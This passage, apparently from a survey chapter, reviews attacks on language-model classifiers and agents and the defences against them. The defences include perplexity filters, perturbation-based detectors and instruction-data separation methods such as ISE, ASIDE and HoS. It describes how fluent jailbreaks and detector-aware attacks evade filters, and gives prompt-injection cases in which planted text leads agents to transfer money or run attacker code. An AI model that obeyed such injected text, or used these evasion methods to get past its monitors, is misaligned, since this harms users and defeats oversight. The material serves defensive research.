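Grammatical errors can also be used to attack language models. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) collected error patterns from English essays by students in Singapore who were not native speakers. They added eight kinds of error, including wrong articles, prepositions and verb forms, to clean test sentences in two ways.

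One method placed errors at random, in the proportions found in the essays, and changed between 2% and 10% of the models' correct answers. The other searched for the most damaging errors and changed 29% on average, while altering about 9% of the words, compared with 13–15% for the random method. On SST-2, random errors changed 4.7% of BERT's answers, a simple search changed 33.5%, and a genetic search changed 58.5%.

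Some of these edits were not strictly errors, because the "word choice" category replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary. Some of the damage therefore came from ordinary synonym swaps. The random errors are better evidence about honest writers, and they caused a small but real loss of accuracy.

Translation models have similar difficulties. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put a single wrong article, preposition or noun ending into sentences from European Parliament debates. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. For English to Spanish, where clean sentences scored between about 76 and 79, one error typically lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

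Training on such errors removed most of the loss. For wrong prepositions, the gap between clean and faulty sentences fell from 1.36 to 0.28 points for M2M100, a model that translates between 100 languages. After training on the errors, the model scored 77.51 on clean text, compared with 77.14 after the same training on clean sentences, so the added robustness did not reduce its performance on clean text.

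Issam and colleagues also examined how the models process an ungrammatical word. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's representations to identify the wrong word, and its accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers. Across all the layers, the word's representation moved closer to that of the correct form. They conclude that the model first detects the error, then corrects it.

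Yin and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could locate errors from the internal representations of BERT and similar models. Designers could use such a classifier to flag text, but they could not tell from an error alone whether the writer meant harm.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters replace grammar rules with a language model's probabilities. For a text of n tokens, the perplexity is

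PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading those before it. The filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Improbable text is often unusual for innocent reasons, however, and harmful edits can be quite probable.

In an example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 500 would flag the harmless typo but pass "This film is bad", which reverses the original meaning.

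These filters often miss grammatical synonym swaps. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) reports that a perplexity filter caught 48.7% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB reviews but only 24.5% of those from TFAdjusted, a stricter version. A detector based on the classifier's internal representations caught more than 96% of both.

A short attack can also have little effect on the average for a long text. Suppose 90 tokens of a prompt have an average negative log probability of 3, which corresponds to a perplexity of 20, and ten attacked tokens average 8, a perplexity of about 2,980. The whole prompt then averages 3.5, a perplexity of only 33. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches separately and flagging the prompt if any of them is too improbable.

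Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both filters on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. They set each threshold just high enough to let through every prompt in a collection of plain harmful requests. The filters then caught almost all the nonsense strings produced by GCG, the attack used earlier against Vicuna.

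But the filters also flagged ordinary instructions. Averaged over five models, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% across the models. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, about nine in ten of the windowed filter's alarms would be false at its average rate, even if it caught every attack. Jain and colleagues considered the rate of false alarms too high to reject flagged prompts outright and suggested passing them to other defences.

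Jain and colleagues also tested attacks optimised for fluency as well as for success. Nearly all of these passed the plain filter, and about 20% passed the windowed one. But attacks this fluent worked about as rarely as harmful requests with no attack added. The team attributed the filters' success partly to the weak optimisation methods then available and left open whether better ones would appear.

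### Later attacks and a filter that accumulates evidence

Newer methods have produced jailbreaks that are both fluent and effective. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) compared 1,012 attacked prompts from five methods with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity.

The table shows the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

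| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best windowed filter | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accumulating detector | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity did poorly because of the choice of harmless prompts, so the result does not show how well that filter would work on everyday traffic. The windowed filter still worked fairly well because fluent attacks can contain short improbable stretches.

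The third detector looks for a lasting change within a prompt. At each token, it measures the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, the same measure of uncertainty that BLT uses to place its patches. It subtracts the median entropy over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions, and divides by a measure of the usual spread. This gives a standardised value Zₜ for each token of the user's text. The detector then keeps a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

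Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

Suppose the alarm threshold is 4. A single spike of 3 followed by two values of −1.5 takes the sum to 3 and back to 0, with no alarm. Four values of 1 in a row take the sum to 4 and trigger an alarm. The last point where the sum was zero indicates roughly where the attack began.

Most of the improvement comes from adding up the evidence across tokens. On Llama 2, the running sum reached an F1 score of 0.82 using entropy and 0.87 using each token's improbability, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter.

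The detector still makes many mistakes on difficult prompts. On Llama 2, about a fifth of its alarms were for harmless prompts, in a test set that was half attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using it to decide which prompts a slower safety model should check. In a separate test where 4.2% of prompts were attacks, this cut calls to Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe requests, by 17–22% without making detection worse. They also warn that attackers could adapt to the detector.

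Some attacks contain no improbable passages. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report that a perplexity detector flagged none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that documents planted to mislead a financial question-answering system had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for honest documents, so a perplexity filter would have blocked the honest ones first.

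### Who bears the false alarms

In the Singapore essays, about 6% of words contained errors and the average sentence had 20 words, or roughly 1.2 errors per sentence. A five-sentence message by one of these students would contain about six errors. A filter strict enough to block an attack with one or two grammatical slips would therefore also block many second-language writers. Having people check the flagged texts would not fully solve the problem, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suspected a fifth of the unaltered reviews.

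The effect of perplexity filters on these writers is less clear. The best-known evidence of bias comes from programs designed to recognise AI-written text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a test of seven such programs on English-exam essays by Chinese students, in which one program labelled nearly 98% of the essays as machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) links this bias to the narrower range of words and sentence structures that second-language writers tend to use.

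Those programs flag text that is too predictable, whereas an attack filter flags text that is too unpredictable. A narrow vocabulary could therefore help a second-language writer pass an attack filter, while grammatical errors would make a false alarm more likely. None of these studies measured which effect is stronger. Alshaalan and Rodrigues note that multilingual and noisy prompts can have high perplexity, and they recommend checking false positive rates separately for each language and subject. Programmers and mathematicians may also trigger false alarms because code, web addresses and formulas naturally have high perplexity, as Google's researchers warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

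Perplexity filters may also favour machine-written text over human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that the median perplexity of text from language models was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human writing. A filter can therefore be less likely to flag an attack written by a language model than an honest message written by a person.

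## Detecting attacks by how the classifier reacts

A fluent attack can pass a grammar checker and a perplexity filter, but it still has to change the classifier's answer. Attack programs usually stop at the first set of edits that works, which tends to leave the text just across the boundary between two labels. The edits also depend on one another, so hiding one can restore the correct label. Clean texts are usually more stable because several words support the right answer. A detector can therefore alter suspect words and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

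Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, tested this idea on 1,000 news articles that a small convolutional network classified correctly. They attacked the articles with TextFooler, then replaced random words in both the clean and attacked versions with a symbol for "unknown", regardless of whether TextFooler had changed them. With 40% of the words hidden, the network still classified more than 90% of the clean articles correctly and returned to the correct label on half of the attacked ones.

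### Replacing rare words with common ones

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) measured this by counting how often each word appears in the classifier's training data. In PWWS attacks on long film reviews, the natural logarithm of a word's frequency averaged 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their replacements, so a typical original word was about 12 times as common as its replacement.

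Their detector, FGWS, reverses such swaps and watches the classifier:

1. It finds every word whose frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, it collects dictionary synonyms and words with similar embeddings, and picks the most common.
3. It makes the replacement if the new word is more common than the old one.
4. It runs the classifier on both versions and compares the scores.

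If y is the label that the classifier f predicts for the text X, and X′ is the rewritten text, FGWS flags X when

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

For example, RoBERTa classified "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", RoBERTa classified the text as negative with 56.3% confidence. When FGWS replaced the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", confidence in "negative" fell by 56 points to about 0.1%, which reveals the attack.

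Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of the clean texts in a validation set. Against four attack methods on RoBERTa, FGWS caught 76–92% of the adversarial texts made from long reviews, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. On the short reviews of SST-2, it caught only 57–75%, with a false positive rate of 11.4%.

FGWS depends on attackers using rare words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues restricted the attacks to replacements as common as the original words. The attacks were much less successful because fewer replacements were available, but the researchers left open whether FGWS would catch the ones that still worked.

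### Hiding one word at a time

Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, dropped the assumption about rare words. Their detector, WDR, hides each word in turn and records the classifier's margin:

WDRᵢ = (score of y*) − (highest score of any other label),

where y* is the label that the classifier predicts for the full text, and both scores are for the text without word i. A negative value means that hiding the word changes the prediction. The table shows the values for a review that called a film "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier changed its answer to "positive".

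| Hidden word | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

No single word determines the original review's label, not even "worst". In the attacked review, hiding either substituted word restores the correct label. Hiding "absolutely", which the attack did not change, also removes most of the margin.

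WDR sorts these values and passes them to a set of decision trees, which learn to separate attacked texts from clean ones. Mosca and colleagues trained the trees on 3,000 long film reviews, half of them attacked with PWWS, then tested them on other attacks without retraining. WDR's F1 score was 94.2% on TextFooler and 88.0% on BAE, compared with 86.0% and 65.6% for FGWS.

WDR did worse on short film reviews, with F1 scores of 68–74% for three attacks. In a short clean review, hiding the one word that carries the sentiment produces the same reaction from the classifier as hiding an attacker's substitute word.

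False alarms are a problem on long reviews too. At its default setting, WDR caught 95.2% of PWWS attacks and had a false positive rate of 10.5%. A more cautious setting caught 98.4% but raised the false positive rate to 17.7%. If one review in a hundred were an attack, only about one in twelve alarms at the default setting would be correct. WDR also calls the classifier once per word, or about 230 times for the average long review.

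### Repairing the suspect words

An earlier system, DISP, looks for suspect words without using the classifier, then tries to repair them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) built it from two BERT models in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. The first model predicts from the context whether each token has been altered. The second hides each suspect token and predicts the missing word's embedding from the two tokens on either side. DISP inserts the word with the closest embedding and gives the repaired text to the classifier.

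For each review, the researchers tried 50 random edits of a given type and kept one that changed the classifier's answer, if any did. DISP raised BERT's accuracy under these attacks from 63.5% to 80.8% on SST-2 and from 85.7% to 93.1% on long reviews. Accuracy on clean text fell by at most half a percentage point.

Some of DISP's repairs lost the text's meaning. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", which left nothing negative in the sentence. In a favourable review with three misspellings, it changed "funtny" to "silly", and the classifier labelled the review negative.

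DISP can also defeat an attack without finding the edit. When the attack on long reviews swapped words for others with similar embeddings, DISP identified only 21% of the swapped words, but accuracy still rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% on clean text. DISP's changes to other words probably disrupted the attack, much as random masking did in the experiment on news articles.

### A vote that also raises an alarm

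Wang, Xiong and He's detector makes 25 copies of a text and, in each, replaces 60–80% of the words with random synonyms, leaving the most common words alone. It adds up the classifier's scores for each label over the copies and picks the label with the highest total. If that label differs from the one the classifier gave the text as received, the detector flags the text as an attack and returns the new label.

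The copies resemble those in randomised smoothing, but this method provides no certificate. It returns the label that wins the vote whether or not it flags the text as adversarial, so it is also a robust classifier, and its accuracy figures measure how often the vote is correct. On long film reviews, BERT's accuracy averaged 14.6% over five attacks. DISP raised it to 66.6%, FGWS to 82.0% and the voting detector to 88.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean text.

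### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, or GPS, measures the reaction inside the classifier instead of in its scores. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which the AAAI 2026 conference accepted, first rank the words by the size of their gradients. GPS then hides the top 20 words one at a time. If e is the average of the classifier's final token representations for the full text, and eₖ is the same average with word k hidden, the word's sensitivity is

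sₖ = 1 − cos(e, eₖ).

A small recurrent network reads the importance and sensitivity of these words in their original order and decides whether the text is an attack.

Sensitivity averaged 0.028 in attacked texts and 0.014 in clean ones. It was also twice as high in attacked texts when GPS hid randomly chosen words, so the instability is not limited to the words the attacker changed. Choosing words by their gradients still improved detection. For TextFooler attacks on long reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, detection accuracy was 91.9% using gradients and 84.6% using random words.

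GPS averaged 88.5% accuracy across 18 combinations of texts, attacks and classifiers. Tuck and Verma report accuracy above 85%, but it was lower in five of the six tests with BERT-Attack, which chooses replacement words to fit the context. The lowest result was 75.5%. The table shows how well GPS detected attacks that were not in its training data.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | F1 |
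|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.92 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.84 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.88 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.86 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.88 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.65 |

GPS usually adapted well to new attacks, but training on misspellings prepared it poorly for BERT-Attack. If half the texts in a test set are attacks, flagging every text gives an F1 score of 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.65 in the last row.

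*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects attacks without training on them. It uses ELECTRA, an existing language model that was trained on ordinary sentences in which a second model had replaced some words with plausible alternatives. ELECTRA had to identify which words were original, which is close to the task of finding an attacker's substitutes.

RTD-Guard hides the five tokens that ELECTRA scores as most likely to be replacements. It flags the text if hiding them shifts the classifier's confidence in the answer it gave with all tokens visible by more than 0.3 (a squared difference above 0.09). In one news article, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's answer changed from "science and technology" to "world news", with a confidence of 0.54. With the suspect tokens hidden, the classifier gave "science and technology" a probability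 of 0.96. Its confidence in "world news" had therefore fallen by at least 0.50, which exceeds the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues tested four word-swapping attacks on news articles, film reviews and restaurant reviews, with BERT as the classifier. At a false positive rate of 10%, RTD-Guard caught 96–100% of the attacks, WDR caught 91–100% and FGWS caught 62–91%. RTD-Guard caught at least 98% of BAE attacks, even though BAE chooses words to fit their context. RTD-Guard took 35 seconds to check 2,444 news articles, compared with 78 seconds for FGWS and 384 for WDR.

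RTD-Guard probably does well because it looks for words that are out of place rather than words that matter to the prediction. In a clean review, the most important word may be "powerful", and hiding it can cause a false alarm. The oddest words in a clean text are more often names or rare terms, which the classifier doesn't need. However, RTD-Guard relies on ELECTRA, which works in only one language, so other languages need their own version.

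| Detector | Words it alters | Calls to the classifier per text | Use of attacked texts in its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Rare words | 2 | To set a threshold |
| WDR | Every word in turn | About one per word | To train the detector |
| DISP | Words that BERT finds suspicious | 1 | To train on random edits |
| Voting detector | Random words in 25 copies | 26 | None for training |
| GPS | 20 words with large gradients | 21, plus access to gradients | To train the detector |
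| RTD-Guard | Five words that ELECTRA finds suspicious | 2 | None for training |

The tests of GPS and RTD-Guard included only attacks that had fooled the classifier. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, which provides the test texts for RTD-Guard, points out that including failed attacks would make the test harder and perhaps more realistic. The classifier still gives the right answer after a failed attack, so hiding the edited words may barely change its output.

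### When the attacker takes the detector into account

All the results so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Wang and colleagues repeated five attacks on a small convolutional network, letting the attack programs query the detector as they searched for edits. The table shows accuracy on news articles after FGWS or the voting detector corrected the label. With no defence, accuracy was at most 44% under each attack.

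| Attack | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacker informed | Voting, attacker unaware | Voting, attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit once the attacker took it into account. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the attacks avoided rare words. The voting detector lost less than four points under any attack.

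The random copies may have helped the voting detector partly by confusing the search, as they can with other voting classifiers. The test covered only one small network and one set of articles. The researchers left out DISP because attacking it would have taken too much computation.

The other detectors have less evidence behind them. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks on WDR to future work. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker queries only the classifier, so their catch rates for RTD-Guard apply only to attacks that ignore the detector. FGWS also looked strong against attacks that ignored it.

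### Edits that trigger false alarms

An attacker can also target people's trust in a detector. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that the detector raised an alarm while the classifier still gave the right label. A moderator who checks such a text sees that the classifier was right. After enough of these cases, the moderator may stop trusting the detector, or the company may switch it off.

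Rusert tested the attack on the detectors WDR, FGWS and UAPAD. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the classifier's input and flags the text if the label changes. The table shows the average fall in each detector's accuracy, in percentage points, from its accuracy on the same kind of text before any edits.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 26 | 48 | 45 |
| Long film reviews | 20 | 71 | 21 |
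| Short film reviews | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| SST-2 | 55 | 60 | 41 |

In the worst case, FGWS gave the desired answer on only 9% of long reviews and raised an alarm on the rest. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on average because the attack rejected any edit that made them wrong.

Three people then saw the classifier's and detector's labels for selected texts and judged whether each text was an attack. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts attacked with PWWS, but on 41% of the RedHerring texts. They agreed with one another only moderately, and each group of texts contained 40.

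Whether these alarms are errors depends on the detector's purpose. Someone had altered the texts, so a detector meant to catch tampering was right to flag them. Rusert counts the alarms as mistakes because the classifier did not need help. Either way, the alarms take up reviewers' time, as the attacks on Jev did.

As a remedy, Rusert proposes checking how confident the classifier is, since ordinary attacks often leave it unsure and RedHerring edits do not. In a test that used only news articles, dismissing alarms when the classifier was more than about 90% confident raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. But FGWS then caught 88.9% of PWWS attacks, down from 96.8%, because the check also dismisses alarms about attacks that make the classifier confidently wrong. Rusert did not report an attack designed to get around the check.

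Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less. When Rusert ran the attack again, WDR was right on only 12–16% of short reviews, up from 3–11%.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. The proof converts a detector that is robust to perturbations up to size ε into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2.

Let d(x, x̂) be the distance between a clean input x and its altered version x̂. The detector is robust on x if it gives x the correct label y, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. The new classifier receives x̂ and works as follows:

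1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of x′.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label for x̂ must be correct, since x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an input it accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂.

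The search may find a different input x′ instead, but the label will still be right. Going from x to x′ by way of x̂ gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector must therefore reject x′ or label it y. The search only returns inputs that the detector accepts, so the label is y.

The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If all valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a certain number of errors, the receiver can correct about half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

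The classifier is impractical because, for an image, it would have to search a continuous region with a very large number of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts, and there is no reliable way to do this. However, it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that this matters because the robustness of image classifiers appears to be limited by a lack of data, not of computing power.

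### Fourteen image detectors

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims for 14 published image detectors. For each one, he estimated the share of images on which it was robust, using the lower limit

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images).

He then compared the result with the best known classifier at half the perturbation size. For example, the published results for a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied that it was robust on at least 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. By the proof, this would give a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 1.45, whereas the best existing classifier had 30%.

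The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers better than any known at the time, although none of the papers mentioned such an advance. The proof does not show that the claims were false, but Tramèr considers errors more likely than an unnoticed breakthrough. Most of the detectors had faced only static attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

Certified methods, which have proven guarantees, fit the theory much better. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of images at one perturbation size, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at twice that size.

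### From pixels to edits

The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule behind the calculation for x′. Levenshtein distance does, so if two edits turn x into x̂ and two more turn x̂ into x′, at most four edits separate x from x′. A detector that is robust to any four character edits would therefore give a classifier that is robust to any two. The same argument applies when distance is the number of replaced words.

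The search is also finite for text, and it may be practical for very small edits. If the detector is robust to two character edits, the classifier only has to search texts that are one edit away. In the LipsLev experiments, a news article had at most 85,686 such texts. If the detector is robust to four edits, the classifier has to search texts up to two edits away, and the number rises to several billion. If an attacker can change 46 words of a 230-word review, the search covers changes to 23 words, which gives more than 10⁵⁰ versions with ten substitutes per word.

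The same check applies to text detectors. On news articles, RTD-Guard had a false positive rate of 10% and missed 1.9% of PWWS attacks. The classifier's error rate on clean text was 7.5%. From these rates, Tramèr's formula gives an accuracy of at least 80.6%. If that figure held against every change to eight words of an article, a classifier would exist with 80.6% accuracy against every change to four words. RanMASK's reported certificates cover changes to about four words for only around half of such articles. Zhu and colleagues do not claim robustness to every change, and the comparison suggests their result for one static attack should not be taken as such a claim.

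Changing one word of a text can also change its correct label, which is rarer with small changes to pixels. "This film is good" and "This film is bad" differ by one word, and both are ordinary clean texts. A detector should accept both and label each correctly, but to be robust to one-word changes to the first, it would have to reject the second or label it positive, so no detector can be robust on both. Tramèr describes a similar case with handwritten digits, where the distance over which one detector was claimed to be robust was larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit.

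Allowing only edits that preserve meaning removes this conflict, but then the proof may no longer apply. Several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one, so x′ may be an acceptable rewording of x̂ but not of x. The proof also divides the perturbation size by two, and there is no size to divide if the attacker can replace every word with any synonym listed for it in a table. Tramèr's proof therefore leaves open whether detecting synonym swaps and paraphrases is fundamentally easier than classifying them correctly.

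## Keeping instructions and data apart inside a language model

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model should only read. The attacker usually wants the model to take a wrong action, not just produce a wrong label as in the attacks on classifiers described so far. The risk is greatest for agents, language models that use software tools to do things such as send email or run code.

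Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the details of an invitation, and one message in the inbox contains an order to transfer money. The agent should read that message but not make the transfer. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident of this kind. An attacker posted a problem report with a specially written title on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

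An injected instruction can be fluent, correctly spelled and identical to one a user might give. Only its source makes it an attack, so a robust model has to track where each part of its input came from.

### One embedding for two sources

A standard model looks up every token's embedding in a single table, so "transfer" has the same embedding in the user's request as on a web page. The model also receives each token's position, but the position does not identify who wrote the token. The model has to infer the source from context, mainly from role tags. These are special tokens that developers put around each part of the input to mark it as, say, the user's message or a tool's output.

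*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of role tags. Only a few tokens identify the source of the text, so their influence can fade over a long document, and attackers can forge the tags. Well-written software keeps outside text inside its proper tags, as Chen and colleagues note, but imitation tags within that text can still mislead a model.

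Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of roles. They put the same passages of web text inside five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token between its layers. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they put real user messages inside the tags for tool output, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% in the four models tested, because the wording of the messages outweighed the tags.

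This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, and grouped them by how strongly the classifier scored the injected command as user text. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest.

### Adding a role to every token

Wu and colleagues' method, ISE, marks the role on every token instead of only at the edges of a passage. The model learns one extra list of numbers for each of four roles: system instructions, user instructions, outside data and its own output. It adds the right list to each token's embedding:

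input for token m = E[xₘ] + S[hₘ].

E is the ordinary table of embeddings, xₘ is the token, S is the table of role offsets and hₘ is the role. In a model with 4,096-number embeddings, the offsets add only 16,384 parameters. The software around the model sets hₘ, so text on a web page cannot change it.

Wu and colleagues tested ISE on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B, using injections that told it to print a certain word. After ordinary training, the model with role tags alone ignored 50.6% of the injections on average, and adding role offsets raised this to 66.4%. When the training data also contained injected instructions, the model with tags alone ignored 99.2%. That training did not include attacks that used both the beginning and the end of the data, and against these the offsets raised the figure from 82.9% to 90.3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ISE offers limited robustness to adaptive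 attacks.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues retested the offsets in *ASIDE* (2025) and found almost no benefit. On Llama 2 13B, with the same kinds of injection, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time with tags alone and 44.2% with offsets. The two groups used different versions of the training data, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Their examination of Llama 3.1 8B suggests why the offsets do so little. In the first layer of the ISE version, a simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about what it was for a standard model, which means that much of the added information had faded.

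### Rotating the embeddings of data

Zverev and colleagues' own method, ASIDE, turns every data embedding by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and changes each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). If the embedding of "transfer" begins 0.3, 0.5, −0.2, 0.4, the same word on a web page gets −0.5, 0.3, −0.4, −0.2. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives

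−0.15 + 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0,

which confirms that they are at right angles.

Learning a separate table of data embeddings would double the size of the embedding layer and require large amounts of training text labelled by role. The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the distances between words, so the model can still use much of what it has learned about them. The model needs further training to work with rotated text, for which Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers, and no attacks.

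The ASIDE paper first measured how well models separate instructions from data by adding an unrelated instruction to a prompt, once among the instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and not in the second. Across six models, ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) over standard models with role tags.

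Mistral's gain is the largest but also the least certain, because its rate of following instructions in this test fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, while the other models' rates changed much less or rose. Zverev and colleagues attribute the fall to a brittle measure, because Mistral did slightly better on another test of general ability.

They then tested prompt injections. The BIPIA tests hide instructions in emails, web pages, tables and code, and the StruQ tests add an instruction to print a word. The table shows average attack success rates across the six models.

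| Test | Standard model with role tags | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ in-distribution (injection after the data) | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ out-of-distribution (injection before and after the data) | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE has the lowest average on every test, but on the last test almost all of the improvement comes from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. The other four models average about 50% with role tags and 49% with ASIDE.

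In Llama 3.1 8B, ASIDE's rotation kept instructions and data easier to separate through the later layers than ISE's offsets did. When Zverev and colleagues used unrotated embeddings for the injected words but kept the rest of the data rotated, the model followed the injection almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself provides protection. However, all these injections were static, so the results do not show how well ASIDE would withstand an attacker who searched for its weaknesses.

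### Gates on attention heads

Each transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Some heads copy text, for example, while others help the model follow instructions. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour in a defence called HoS, in which each head learns how much attention to give to untrusted text.

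The software first labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, which includes the role tags. Each head has a gate for every pairing of the token doing the attending with the token receiving the attention. If sᵢⱼ is the ordinary score between tokens i and j, HoS changes it to

sᵢⱼ + log σ(g), with σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the learned number for that pairing. Attention then raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since

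e^(s + log σ(g)) = σ(g) · e^s,

the gate multiplies the token's weight by σ(g), a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose an attention head divides its weight equally between a user's request and an injected instruction. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights become 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or about 91% and 9%. Robust averaging, described earlier, discounts tokens whose values lie far from the rest, whereas HoS discounts tokens from untrusted sources even if their values are typical.

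A high enough original score can offset this kind of gate. An injected instruction whose original score was higher by log 10, or about 2.3, would regain its equal share.

HoS trains only the gates and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. The gates have 46,080 parameters in Llama 3.3 70B and 18,432 in GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI.

### SecAlign and its training

Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with SecAlign, a defence that works through training. Its developers take an instruction with accompanying data and insert a second instruction into the data. They then generate a good response, which answers the user, and a bad one, which follows the insertion. Training minimises

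−log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where y₊ is the good response, y₋ the bad one, and β a constant. The probabilities π come from the model in training and π₀ from the original model. The error falls as the new model prefers the good response more strongly than the original did.

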